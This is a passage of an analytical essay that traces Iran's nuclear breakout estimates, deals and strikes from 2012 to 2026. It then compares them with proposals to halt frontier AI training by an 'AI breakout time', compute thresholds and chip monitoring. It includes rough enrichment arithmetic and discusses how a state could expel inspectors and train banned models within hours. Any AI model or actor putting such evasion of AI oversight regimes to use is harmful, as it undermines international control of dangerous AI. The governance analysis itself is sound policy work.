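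The value of a year's warning also depends on what governments would do with it. Jon Wolfsthal, who had worked on the National Security Council under President Obama, wrote in 2022 that the aim was to leave enough time for an international response. Crisis Group saw little practical difference between six, twelve and 24 months, since the United States could launch air strikes within days. FPRI, which was far more hostile to the deal, also thought a few weeks would be enough for strikes. Still, the main reason to want a longer warning is to allow time for sanctions and diplomacy, which take months. FPRI doubted that diplomacy could work once Iran's leaders had begun a dash for a bomb, because it saw no reason to expect them to turn back. It thought the prospect of a prompt attack might do more to stop them from starting.

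## What governments did on the strength of breakout estimates, 2012 to 2026

Governments used estimates of Iran's breakout time to set a red line, negotiate two deals and justify two bombing campaigns. Iran is the best available test of a trigger based on a precursor, because inspectors counted its uranium and reported the totals for most of the period. The table shows how the estimates changed.

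| Date | Iran's enriched uranium | Estimated breakout time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | About 200 kg at 20% and 7,600 kg at 3.5% | 2–3 months | An interim deal ended enrichment to 20% |
| January 2019 | Within the 2015 limits | About 12 months | Iran began to exceed the limits that summer, a year after the US withdrawal |
| June 2020 | 1,088 kg at up to 4.5% | 3–6 months | Iran moved to 20% and then 60% in 2021 |
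| March 2022 | A growing stock at 60% | As little as a week | No new deal, and no air strikes on the enrichment plants for three years |
| May 2025 | About 409 kg at 60% | Probably under a week | Israel and the United States bombed the plants in June |
| November 2026 | Unknown; 440.9 kg at 60% in June 2025 | None that rests on inspections | Deadlock |

### Netanyahu's red line

On 27 September 2012, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, held up a drawing of a bomb at the UN General Assembly and drew a red line near the top. He said other countries had to stop Iran before it finished the second stage of enrichment, when it would have enough uranium enriched to 20% to enrich further for one bomb. He expected Iran to reach that point by the following spring or summer, and said it would then need a few months, possibly a few weeks, to make the weapons-grade uranium.

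Netanyahu also said he had drawn the line at enrichment because it takes thousands of centrifuges in large plants, which other countries can see and bomb. Engineers could make a detonator, he said, in a workshop the size of a classroom. This is the argument for acting on a precursor, and he backed it with a threat of force.

The line corresponded to the amount of uranium enriched to 20% needed for one bomb, which the Arms Control Association's *Background and Status of Iran's Nuclear Program* puts at 240 to 250 kg. By January 2014, Iran had made 447 kg in total but held only about 209 kg as gas. It had been turning the rest into uranium oxide powder at Isfahan, officially to make fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. Turning the powder back into gas would have taken several months, and inspectors would very probably have noticed.

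It is hard to say how much of this Netanyahu caused. Iran had begun the conversion before he spoke, and a reactor that makes medical isotopes needs fuel. But experts cited by the Arms Control Association thought Iran had made far more 20% uranium than it could realistically use, so the fuel explanation is incomplete. Iran's conduct is consistent with avoiding the line deliberately, but also with staying below it for other reasons.

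Netanyahu's line also covered only the stock of 20% uranium, and Iran kept expanding everything else. During 2013, it installed about 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges at Natanz, though they were not yet enriching. By November, it also had 15,420 IR-1s there, of which about 9,200 were running. Iran therefore had a breakout time of two to three months while still on the permitted side of the line.

### Two deals, the American withdrawal and Iran's response

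The interim deal of November 2013 first targeted uranium enriched to 20%. Iran stopped producing it and by May 2014 had cut its stock in the form of uranium hexafluoride gas from about 209 kg to 38.4 kg. Its stock of uranium enriched to 3.5% kept growing, from about 7,600 kg to 8,474 kg. The 2015 deal then capped all the main inputs to breakout time, which raised the official estimate to twelve months.

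President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although the breakout estimate had not shortened. In January 2019 the US director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, still put it at about a year, and the Arms Control Association notes that Iran was fully implementing the deal at the time. Trump objected that even if Iran complied fully, it could be on the verge of breakout within a short time, because the limits would expire.

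This had some merit, since the Institute for Science and International Security expected breakout time to be only four months by January 2029. But after the United States withdrew, breakout time fell to a similar level by June 2020, more than eight years sooner. Iran chose to break the limits, and the United States had already removed most of the benefits Iran received for keeping them.

Iran waited a year before it responded. It announced its first step in May 2019, exceeded the caps on stockpile and enrichment level in July, and by June 2020 was enriching to 4.5% with more than 6,100 IR-1 centrifuges and several hundred advanced ones. It told the IAEA about each step in advance and said it would reverse them all if it got sanctions relief. The Arms Control Association read this as bargaining, since a state rushing to build a bomb would be unlikely to announce it. According to a leaked assessment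 for Israel's defence minister, Iran could in June 2020 make the uranium for a weapon in six months but would need about two years to build one.

Iran later took larger steps. It resumed enrichment to 20% in January 2021 and began enriching to 60% that April, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi* dates significant limits on inspectors' access to 2021, when Iran kept them out of a centrifuge workshop at Karaj despite an agreement to let them in. That autumn, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said the refusal was holding up the restoration of monitoring across the country.

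For thirty-nine months after the one-week estimate of March 2022, Iran did not build a bomb and no one attacked its enrichment plants from the air. A one-week breakout time was therefore not proof that a weapon was imminent. But fear of an attack may have held Iran back, in which case the short estimate reflected a real danger that other governments were managing.

Another weakness of breakout time is that it covers only the first bomb, so it hardly changes once a state has enough highly enriched uranium for one. Iran eventually had ten times that much. The estimate stayed at about a week while the number of bombs Iran could make from its stock kept rising. A trigger for this stage would have needed a different measure, such as the total stock of uranium enriched to 60%.

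### The strikes of June 2025

The Board based its finding of non-compliance on 12 June 2025 on Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared sites, not on breakout time. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text of the IAEA's latest report on Iran, sets out these grounds. Israel attacked Iran the next day. The United States and Iran had planned another round of talks for 15 June.

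Officials made several claims about time in those weeks, and they were measuring different things:

- In May, the US Defense Intelligence Agency put breakout time at probably less than a week.
- On 10 June, General Michael Kurilla, the head of US forces in the Middle East, told Congress that Iran could make its first 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium in roughly a week and enough for up to ten weapons in three weeks.
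- On 13 June, Netanyahu said Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for nine bombs and could produce a nuclear weapon within a few months or a year. He also said it had begun taking steps to turn the uranium into weapons.
- On 19 June, three days before the American strikes, the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said Iran would need a couple of weeks to complete a weapon once its supreme leader decided to build one.

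The first two figures are breakout estimates. The other two also include weaponization, yet they range from two weeks to a year. Leavitt's figure is far shorter than Crisis Group's six to eighteen months for weaponization alone, and closer to the estimates for making the uranium. A listener could easily have mistaken a week to make the uranium for a week to make the bomb.

Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites between 13 and 24 June, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants central to the programme, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The IAEA stopped verification when the bombing began and had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety by the end of June. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency. Grossi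 replied that a state can't suspend a safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

### The return of UN sanctions and the war of 2026

Unlike the IAEA's own rules, the 2015 deal included a response fixed in advance. Under the Security Council resolution that endorsed the deal, any party could notify the Council of serious non-performance. The Council's earlier sanctions would then return after 30 days unless it voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could ensure their return by vetoing that vote.

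Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025, and the measures returned on 28 September, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Warns US, E3 Against New IAEA Resolution* records. They include a demand that Iran suspend all enrichment. This mechanism was the closest thing in the Iranian record to a true trigger. Once notice was given, it worked automatically, as written, although Iran disputes its legal basis. But the decision to give notice was political. The three governments waited six years after Iran first broke the limits, and by the time they acted, the known enrichment plants were already in ruins. The United States had tried to use the mechanism in 2020, but most of the Council replied that it had lost the right by leaving the deal.

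Inspections partly recovered for a while. Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on 9 September 2025 on how inspectors would return to all declared sites. By 19 November, inspectors had returned to many of the facilities unaffected by the attacks, according to a statement to the Board by the IAEA (2025). The next day, the Board passed a resolution in which it asked for a full account of Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement finished. On 29 January 2026, the IAEA warned Iran that without information and access the agency would be unable to conclude that nobody had diverted declared material.

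The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and their first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Trump said repeatedly that the aim was to stop Iran from making a nuclear weapon. About a week earlier, his envoy Steve Witkoff had told Fox News that Iran was probably a week away from having bomb-making material. The estimate had been almost the same in May 2025, when inspectors were visiting Iran's plants nearly every day and thousands of centrifuges were running. By February 2026, no inspector had seen the uranium for eight months, and Iranian officials said they had stopped enriching because of the damage, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports. A week was still possible if Iran had working cascades somewhere and could reach the 60% uranium, but nobody had verified either condition.

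A ceasefire followed in April. In June, Trump signed an agreement under which Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). The agreement soon collapsed over control of the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route out of the Persian Gulf, as The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reports. Inspectors have had no access to the uranium, so they can't confirm that Iran diluted any of it.

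The Board's referral of Iran to the Security Council in September 2026 changed little. The Board had already put it off three times, in September and November 2025 and in March 2026, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). Russia and China can veto any new sanctions, and Ali Vaez of Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Within six months of the first referral, in 2006, the Council demanded a halt to enrichment, and it imposed sanctions by December, according to NIAC's *IAEA Referral to UNSC Revives a Two-Decade Dispute as War Complicates Diplomacy* (2026), an account by an Iranian-American advocacy group. Russia and China voted for those measures. The same procedure can therefore lead to a strong response or none, depending on relations among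 the permanent members.

There was still no settlement in early December 2026. The US navy was blockading Iranian ports, and Iran insisted on seven conditions for reopening the strait. CBS News' *Live Updates* reported that Trump said on 4 December it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once it had a new government. Netanyahu's office denied an Associated Press report from that week that he had come close to ordering new attacks and held off when he failed to get American support.

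### What is known about the uranium

The IAEA's latest estimate of Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to up to 60% is 440.9 kg, as of 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. By the IAEA's standard, that is enough for ten weapons if Iran enriches it further. In its report of 1 September 2026, the Agency said it could not establish the stockpile's current size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). It also could not confirm that Iran had stopped enriching.

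Some of the uranium is probably in tunnels at Isfahan. Grossi said in March 2026 that the IAEA believed a large amount of the 60% material was there, and the agency has estimated that more than 200 kg is at a single site. Even if that is right, there is no public estimate of where the remaining material is, up to 240 kg, which is enough for more than five bombs. The IAEA also cannot locate 8,599.6 kg of low enriched uranium, a figure that Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* (2026) takes from Bloomberg.

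On 12 June 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that day and they never went. In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it still did not know the plant's "exact location, status for safeguards purposes or whether it contains nuclear material" (quoted in Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnel complex, which was among the targets of the attack, but a senior diplomat told Reuters that nobody had established where it was.

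A small plant could make enough uranium for a bomb if it started from material enriched to 60%. Producing one bomb's worth at 90%, with tails at 20%, takes about 49 kg of feed and 62 separative work units (SWU). A single cascade of 170 advanced centrifuges, each doing 6 SWU a year, could do that in about three weeks if it wasted nothing. An inspection on 13 June 2025 might have begun to show whether Iran has such a cascade in working order.

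In the November report, the Agency also says it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, as quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. This is very close to the wording in paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153 that lets the Board act. The statement is about what inspectors can verify and is not evidence that Iran has moved any uranium into a weapons programme.

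The two sides disagree about who caused the gap. At the Board's November meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, answered that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, in remarks carried by the state broadcaster PressTV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Days earlier, a deputy foreign minister had said that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war ended for good and Iran's conditions were met. An attack can thus help make verification impossible, and the rules treat an inability to verify as grounds for suspicion.

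### How well limits and force worked

Negotiated limits lengthened breakout time for as long as both sides kept to them. The official estimate stayed at about a year from early 2016 until Iran began to break the limits in mid-2019, and even Albright and Burkhard's lower figure was more than double the two to three months of 2013. Breakout time then fell as Iran exceeded one cap after another. The timing makes another cause unlikely, since Iran had been adding centrifuges and uranium until the interim deal stopped part of that growth.

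The limits were much weaker as a lasting solution. They depended on US sanctions waivers, which one president could end, and they had expiry dates. If the deal had survived, the cap on operating centrifuges would have lapsed on 16 January 2026, six weeks before the war began, although the caps on stockpile and enrichment level would have run until 2031. Critics were right that the deal only bought time, which amounted to at least three and a half years in which inspectors knew how much uranium Iran had declared and where it was.

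Military strikes did more damage to Iran's plants than any agreement had. In July 2025, the Pentagon said the strikes had set Iran's programme back by one to two years, while an early intelligence assessment leaked to the press had put the delay at a few months. Later events fit the longer estimate better. In October 2026, Grossi said there was no indication that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the bombed facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). But he had no inspectors at those sites, and his remark covers only damaged facilities, so it is weak evidence about any plant that outsiders have never located.

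The bombing left inspectors knowing less about Iran's enriched uranium. They are supposed to verify a stock like Iran's every month, according to JNS's *IAEA 'can't provide any information' on Tehran's enriched uranium*, and they have now missed that deadline for well over a year. Iran also contributed by cutting back access from 2021 and by refusing to let inspectors return to the damaged sites after June 2025. But the sharpest losses came with the attacks. Because of the bombing, inspectors left the country in June 2025 and halted their visits to the undamaged sites in February 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief pushes Iran for answers on bombed nuclear sites*.

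Defenders of the strikes can accept all this and still argue that waiting was the greater risk. The IAEA had counted 408.6 kg of 60% uranium on 17 May 2025 and estimated 440.9 kg four weeks later, so Iran was adding most of another bomb's worth every month. With a breakout time of under a week, Iran could have produced the material before inspectors detected the attempt, the Board made a finding and sanctions took effect. Near-daily inspections might have caught an attempt within a day or two, but only at sites inspectors could enter, and Iran had just declared another plant. On this view, a government that waited for proof would have lost its chance to act, and the known damage to Iran's centrifuges justified an uncertain loss of information.

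The argument about timing is sound, because by 2025 a trigger that fired only when Iran began enriching to 90% would have come too late for anything except an immediate military response. But the strikes may not have reduced the danger overall. They removed the slowest and most visible part of the process and apparently left much of its product, the 60% uranium, intact. The net effect depends on how much of that uranium Iran can still reach, whether it has a working cascade, and whether it would have tried to build a bomb if left alone. Eight months later, the two governments that ordered the strikes went to war again with the stated aim of stopping an Iranian bomb, which suggests that they did not think the first delay was enough.

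No one can now measure the delay in breakout time, because inspectors have not had reliable figures for the uranium and centrifuges at Iran's declared sites since June 2025.

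## The case for setting an AI halt by breakout time

The American negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal first decided they wanted one year of warning, then looked for limits on uranium and centrifuges that would provide it. A September 2026 proposal would design a halt to frontier AI training in the same order. Governments would first agree on a minimum AI breakout time, which is the time a capable team would need to get from permitted, available AI to AI defined as dangerous. They would then restrict models, chips and research as much as that minimum requires. This can work only if dangerous AI has a precursor that outsiders can find and count, as inspectors counted Iran's uranium and centrifuges.

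### Training compared with enrichment

Computing power is the usual candidate for that precursor. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) likens training an AI model to enriching uranium. Enrichment plants turn uranium concentrate from mines and mills into low or high enriched uranium, much as developers use chips from chip factories to train models whose ability falls below or above a chosen level. Both processes are slow, expensive and possible to monitor, and their products have both peaceful and harmful uses.

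The comparison is inexact, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote. Training does not use up chips the way enrichment uses up natural uranium. Chips do the processing, so they are closer to centrifuges, and a data centre is closer to an enrichment plant. This difference affects how a halt would have to work. Iran's centrifuges determined how fast it could enrich more uranium, while its stockpile held what it had already enriched. If chips correspond to centrifuges, then trained models correspond to the stockpile, and a limit on chips alone would leave those models in place.

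Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why governments can control chips more easily than the other ingredients of AI:

- Large-scale training needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect it.
- A supplier can refuse to hand over a chip, whereas anyone who has data, an algorithm or a trained model can copy it.
- Developers and regulators can count chips and the operations they perform.
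- A few companies dominate the supply chain, and some steps depend on a single firm.

On the last point, AI compares well with nuclear technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group controls goods that have both nuclear and ordinary uses, and the paper cites a count of between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

The paper also describes where the analogy fails. Chips are not radioactive, so border officials can't detect them the way they detect nuclear material. Enriched uranium has fewer uses than a capable model, so it is easier to guess what its owner wants it for. The most serious difference concerns a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Someone with moderate expertise who obtains the weights can run the model without the computing power needed to train it, whereas a state that obtains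 a bomb design still needs fissile material. Sastry and colleagues nevertheless call the analogy "encouraging", since governments have more or less managed the risks of enrichment for decades. Because weights can be copied, they favor setting up controls before the weights of very capable models are widely available.

### How the breakout proposal would set the limit

The September 2026 proposal defines dangerous AI as AI with either of two abilities. One is full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better successors without human researchers. The other is enabling a biological attack on people, for example by helping someone create and release a new virus. Assessors would estimate how long a skilled team with ample resources would need to reach either ability, starting from the best AI it could lawfully use or otherwise obtain. The parties would set the limit so that this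 estimate is at least two to three years.

Governments could instead freeze every company at today's frontier, ban models above a danger line, or cap the computing power that one company may own or use in one training run. A danger line doesn't account for what happens after someone breaks the rule. A model just below the line may be safe to use but leave a rogue team very little work to do. Current models already help researchers write code and improve training methods, so each generation speeds up work on the next, and the last stretch could be the fastest. Suppose going from 60% to 80% of the way to dangerous AI takes two years, and going from 80% to 100% takes one. A limit at 80% gives other governments one year to stop a breach, and a limit at 60% gives them three, even though neither limit permits a dangerous model.

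Uranium enrichment also speeds up as it proceeds, although the proposal presents the acceleration in AI research as a difference from uranium, on the grounds that every kilogram takes the same work to enrich. A plant has done most of the work of reaching weapons grade by the time it reaches 20%, so the last stretch is short, which is why the Iran deal capped enrichment so low. The nuclear precedent therefore supports the proposal better than the proposal claims. But enrichment gets quicker because the batch shrinks, and engineers can calculate the effect. AI research would get quicker because AI helps to make its successor, and nobody has established how large that effect would be.

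The target of two to three years includes a margin for error so that the true time is at least one year, which the author considers long enough for slow institutions to react. The author would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one year and get four months. Both examples assume that an estimate could be three times too long. An error of that size would reduce a two-year target to eight months, less than the one-year minimum, so three years is the better target. Even a full year may be too little, since the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board took almost fifteen months to move from its 2025 finding on Iran to a referral.

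Allowing for error in this way improves on how the United States presented the Iran deal. The official breakout estimate of twelve months held only if Iran left its better centrifuges in storage. A planner who expects the estimate to be too long, and sets a longer target to compensate, is less exposed to one bad assumption.

### Trading models against chips

Several combinations of limits could produce the same breakout time. The proposal illustrates this with two recent models, OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's somewhat weaker Fable 5.0. A pause that permits GPT-6 and lets each organisation hold some number of chips might give the same breakout time as a pause that stops at Fable 5.0 and permits twice as many chips. The factor of two is only an example, because nobody has measured the actual trade-off. The same principle made the Iran talks workable, because a smaller stockpile could offset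 a larger number of centrifuges. Countries that wanted to keep a stronger model in service could accept fewer chips, and the parties could compare such offers by their breakout times.

The author guesses that full recursive self-improvement is only one to two years away at the current pace, so freezing AI at its present level would not meet the target. The author therefore proposes rolling AI back, and is inclined to destroy the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable 5.1. Deleting the weights would also stop other developers from using these models' answers to train new ones, a cheap way to catch up known as distillation.

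Deleting models can lengthen breakout time only so much, because anyone can keep a copy of a model whose weights are public. According to the proposal, the best of these are six to eight months behind the leading private models. Adding that lag to the author's guess gives a breakout time of 18 to 32 months at the current pace, so deletion alone would fall short of three years. Chip limits would have to make up the difference, and they might well do so, because the industry sets the current pace with enormous numbers of chips and a team breaking the rules would have far fewer. How much longer that team would take is the least certain part of the calculation.

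The limit could also change after the agreement took effect. The proposal would ban research that makes training more efficient, but assumes that some would continue in secret and leak. In its example, the rules permit Model 8, which is 20% more powerful than Model 7, and someone publishes a method that makes training 20% more efficient. The authority in charge should then seriously consider ordering the destruction of Model 8 and lowering the limit to Model 7. If someone instead released the weights of a model above the limit, nobody could recall them, and the authority would reduce the number of chips that any organisation may hold.

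The Iran deal had no limit that tightened as knowledge spread. Its limits were due to loosen on fixed dates, even though Iran's engineers kept learning, which reduced the warning time that a given number of centrifuges allowed. A limit that tightens would correct that weakness, but it would be much harder to enforce. A government would have to order a company to destroy a lawfully built product because of a leak elsewhere. Iran gave up about 97% of its low enriched uranium under the 2015 deal, so states can agree to surrender a stock they already own. But Iran did so once, on terms settled beforehand, and in return for sanctions relief.

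Setting an AI halt by breakout time ties each restriction to the amount of warning it provides. Other governments cannot tell from a cap on computing power alone whether they would have a week or three years to respond to a breach, or when the cap has become too loose. A required breakout time gives the parties a reason to choose one limit over another and a reason, agreed in advance, to change it.

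### The numbers in laws and draft agreements

Lawmakers have already written training-compute thresholds into law, though for milder purposes than halting training. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same figure. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also used 10^26, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, combined 10^26 operations with a training cost above $100 million, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

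These thresholds determine which developers must report, test their models or publish safety plans, but none of them triggers a halt. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues defend this use in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. They point out that a regulator can verify training compute after the run, and that a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Because compute is an imprecise indicator of harm, they would treat crossing a threshold such as 10^26 as a reason to examine a model more closely, not as evidence that it is dangerous, and they would have a procedure for updating the threshold.

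*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a compute threshold to stop training, rather than tests of dangerous abilities, because testers can look only for dangers they have thought of. Regulators can also know how much compute a model will use before it exists, so they can act before it acquires an ability that nobody foresaw. An expert panel would revise the threshold regularly and could lower it whenever tests showed that a new model matched an older one's performance with less compute. The IAEA's significant quantity is based on a similar precaution.

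The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superintelligent AI an extinction risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the Californian figure. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, would have to keep it at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

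The ban would start below the scale at which some existing models were trained. By the paper's estimates, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the permitted compute, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. Scher and colleagues set the threshold this low because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous system, and they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. The draft would still allow the use of existing models, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered civilian nuclear power to states that gave up weapons. The talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* compares the draft with that bargain, with the bans on biological and chemical weapons, and with the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. The speaker warns against concluding that such a treaty would be normal, and says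 only that governments have done similar things before "to some extent".

Sixteen H100s, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Low-precision arithmetic could raise the speed of each chip to about 10^15 and cut the time to two years. A hidden group of this permitted size would therefore be of little use for a banned training run, at least by current methods. Al Ramiah and colleagues report that regulatory proposals often cite 10^20 operations a second for a computing cluster and 10^25 FLOP for a training run. A cluster running at that speed would reach the training figure in about 28 hours. Regulators may be able to use the two figures to identify who deserves attention, but they would have almost no time to intervene.

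Large monitored data centres are a harder problem for the draft agreement. If a government expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s, the chips could perform 10^24 operations in about seven hours. That threshold is deliberately low, so the result would not necessarily be dangerous, but the government could keep training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the concern that existing chips make breakout time too short. They note that if the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this to preserve the benefits of current AI, and rely instead on verification and a willingness to enforce the rules. That choice shortens breakout time by most of a decade, and they do not calculate how much remains.

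The table sets the main nuclear measures beside their closest counterparts in these proposals.

| Nuclear measure | AI counterpart | Proposals and numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Significant quantity: 25 kg of uranium-235 in high enriched form | The smallest training run, or the lowest level of ability, for which a catastrophe cannot be excluded | No agreed unit. The 10^24 FLOP of Scher and colleagues is the closest. The breakout proposal names two dangerous abilities but gives no number. |
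| Timeliness goal: one month to one year | How soon inspectors should discover a banned training run | No number in any of these proposals |
| Breakout time: one year | Time from permitted AI to dangerous AI | Breakout proposal: an estimate of two to three years, so that the true figure is at least one |
| Level cap: 3.67% | The largest training run or most capable model allowed | Scher and colleagues: 10^24 FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite 10^25 as a possible initial ceiling. |
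| Stockpile cap: 300 kg of enriched gas | Trained models that may continue to exist | Breakout proposal: destroy the weights of the strongest models. No general number. |
| Machine cap: 5,060 operating centrifuges | Chips that one organisation may hold | Scher and colleagues: the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Breakout proposal: a cap without a number. |
| Research limits: small-scale tests of a few centrifuge models | A ban on research into more efficient or more capable AI | Scher and colleagues and the breakout proposal. No number, though the former put the people with the relevant skills in the thousands or tens of thousands. |

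Someone has at least described an AI counterpart to every nuclear measure in the table, but the numbers come from different proposals that were not designed to fit together. For example, the 10^24 ceiling applies to new training, while the breakout proposal measures breakout time from the best model already available. If GPT-6 remained in use, a ban on new runs above 10^24 would slow the next advance but leave GPT-6 as the starting point.

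AI has no equivalent of the significant quantity or the timeliness goal. These are serious gaps, because without such numbers nobody can judge whether an inspection schedule is good enough. Supporters of a halt can reply that nuclear safeguards began with the same gaps. The 1972 model agreement left both numbers open, and the IAEA's advisers estimated them five years later. Diplomats could likewise agree on the purpose of an AI treaty and leave the numbers to a technical body. That body would have a harder task than the IAEA's advisers, who could draw on three decades of weapons programmes and knew how much material earlier bombs had used.

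### What AI developers do when they cannot rule out danger

AI companies already have triggers of their own. An analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes "tripwire capabilities", abilities that could pose catastrophic risks and would therefore require strong and possibly costly precautions. By December 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks based on such capabilities, and sixteen companies had announced plans to write their own. A company applies these capability thresholds by testing its models, which becomes difficult when the test results are inconclusive.

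OpenAI has twice chosen caution when faced with such doubts. In July 2025, it launched ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as High in biology, defined in its own framework as able to meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, and applied the corresponding safeguards. According to its system card, the company had no definitive evidence that the model met that definition.

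The second case concerned Critical, the level above High, and led to a pause. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Two days later, the company began releasing the model to a limited set of customers as GPT-6 Astra, in a version that refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks.

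The wording is close to the "cannot be excluded" in the IAEA's definition of a significant quantity. The pause of August 2026 shows that a developer can act on this standard even when stopping work is expensive. It is also evidence against the objection that no serious organisation would interrupt frontier AI work without proof of danger.

But a voluntary finding is a weaker trigger than an international one would be. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests, judged the results and decided when work could resume, and it could have changed any of these. The finding also did not bind any other company. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might have about six months before the nearest Chinese developer caught up. A company that paused alone would presumably have less time, since its closest competitors may be in the same country. This gives each developer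 a reason to keep its pauses short, and an agreement that stopped all of them at once would remove that reason.

OpenAI's findings also came late by the standard of the breakout proposal. Astra already existed when the company expressed its doubt, so the pause involved controlling a model that might already be dangerous. A halt based on breakout time would have to take effect at least a year before anyone could build such a model. Scher and colleagues also want training to stop before a dangerous system exists, because afterwards governments would have to control how people use it as well as how they train new ones.

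Company findings are faster than international ones. OpenAI went from its first public doubt about Astra to a formal rating in 25 days, while the IAEA's Board, in the quicker of its two Iranian cases, took more than four months just to get from a finding to a referral. OpenAI was fast partly because it was judging itself, with full access to the model and no one else to persuade. Under an international agreement, governments would judge one another on incomplete evidence, and the accused government would contest the finding.

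An AI agreement would also restrict the countries that negotiate it, most of all the United States and China, because they lead the field. The parties that negotiated with Iran, by contrast, did not accept the limits they imposed on it, and most of them already had nuclear weapons. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would be the first members of the council that governs the agreement, so each would have a say in whether its own conduct was a breach.

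## The case that AI has no counterpart to enriched uranium

Proposals to halt frontier AI training would count and cap computing power, as inspectors counted Iran's uranium and governments capped it. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argue that no input to AI can play the role of uranium. Their commentary appeared in the online publication AI Frontiers five days after American bombers struck Iran's enrichment plants.

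Critics of the comparison argue, first, that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, so limiting it means giving up more benefits. Second, they argue that nobody can withhold AI's inputs the way suppliers withhold fissile material. Third, they argue that AI's strategic value increases gradually, whereas a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not.

### The cost of limiting a general-purpose technology

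Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and Horowitz and Kahn consider weapons the most important geopolitical use of nuclear fission. They expect AI to be used mostly for commercial purposes, or for military purposes other than weapons, such as decision support. AI may help a country build weapons of mass destruction, but so does having more people with physics doctorates, which governments don't regulate the way they regulate weapons.

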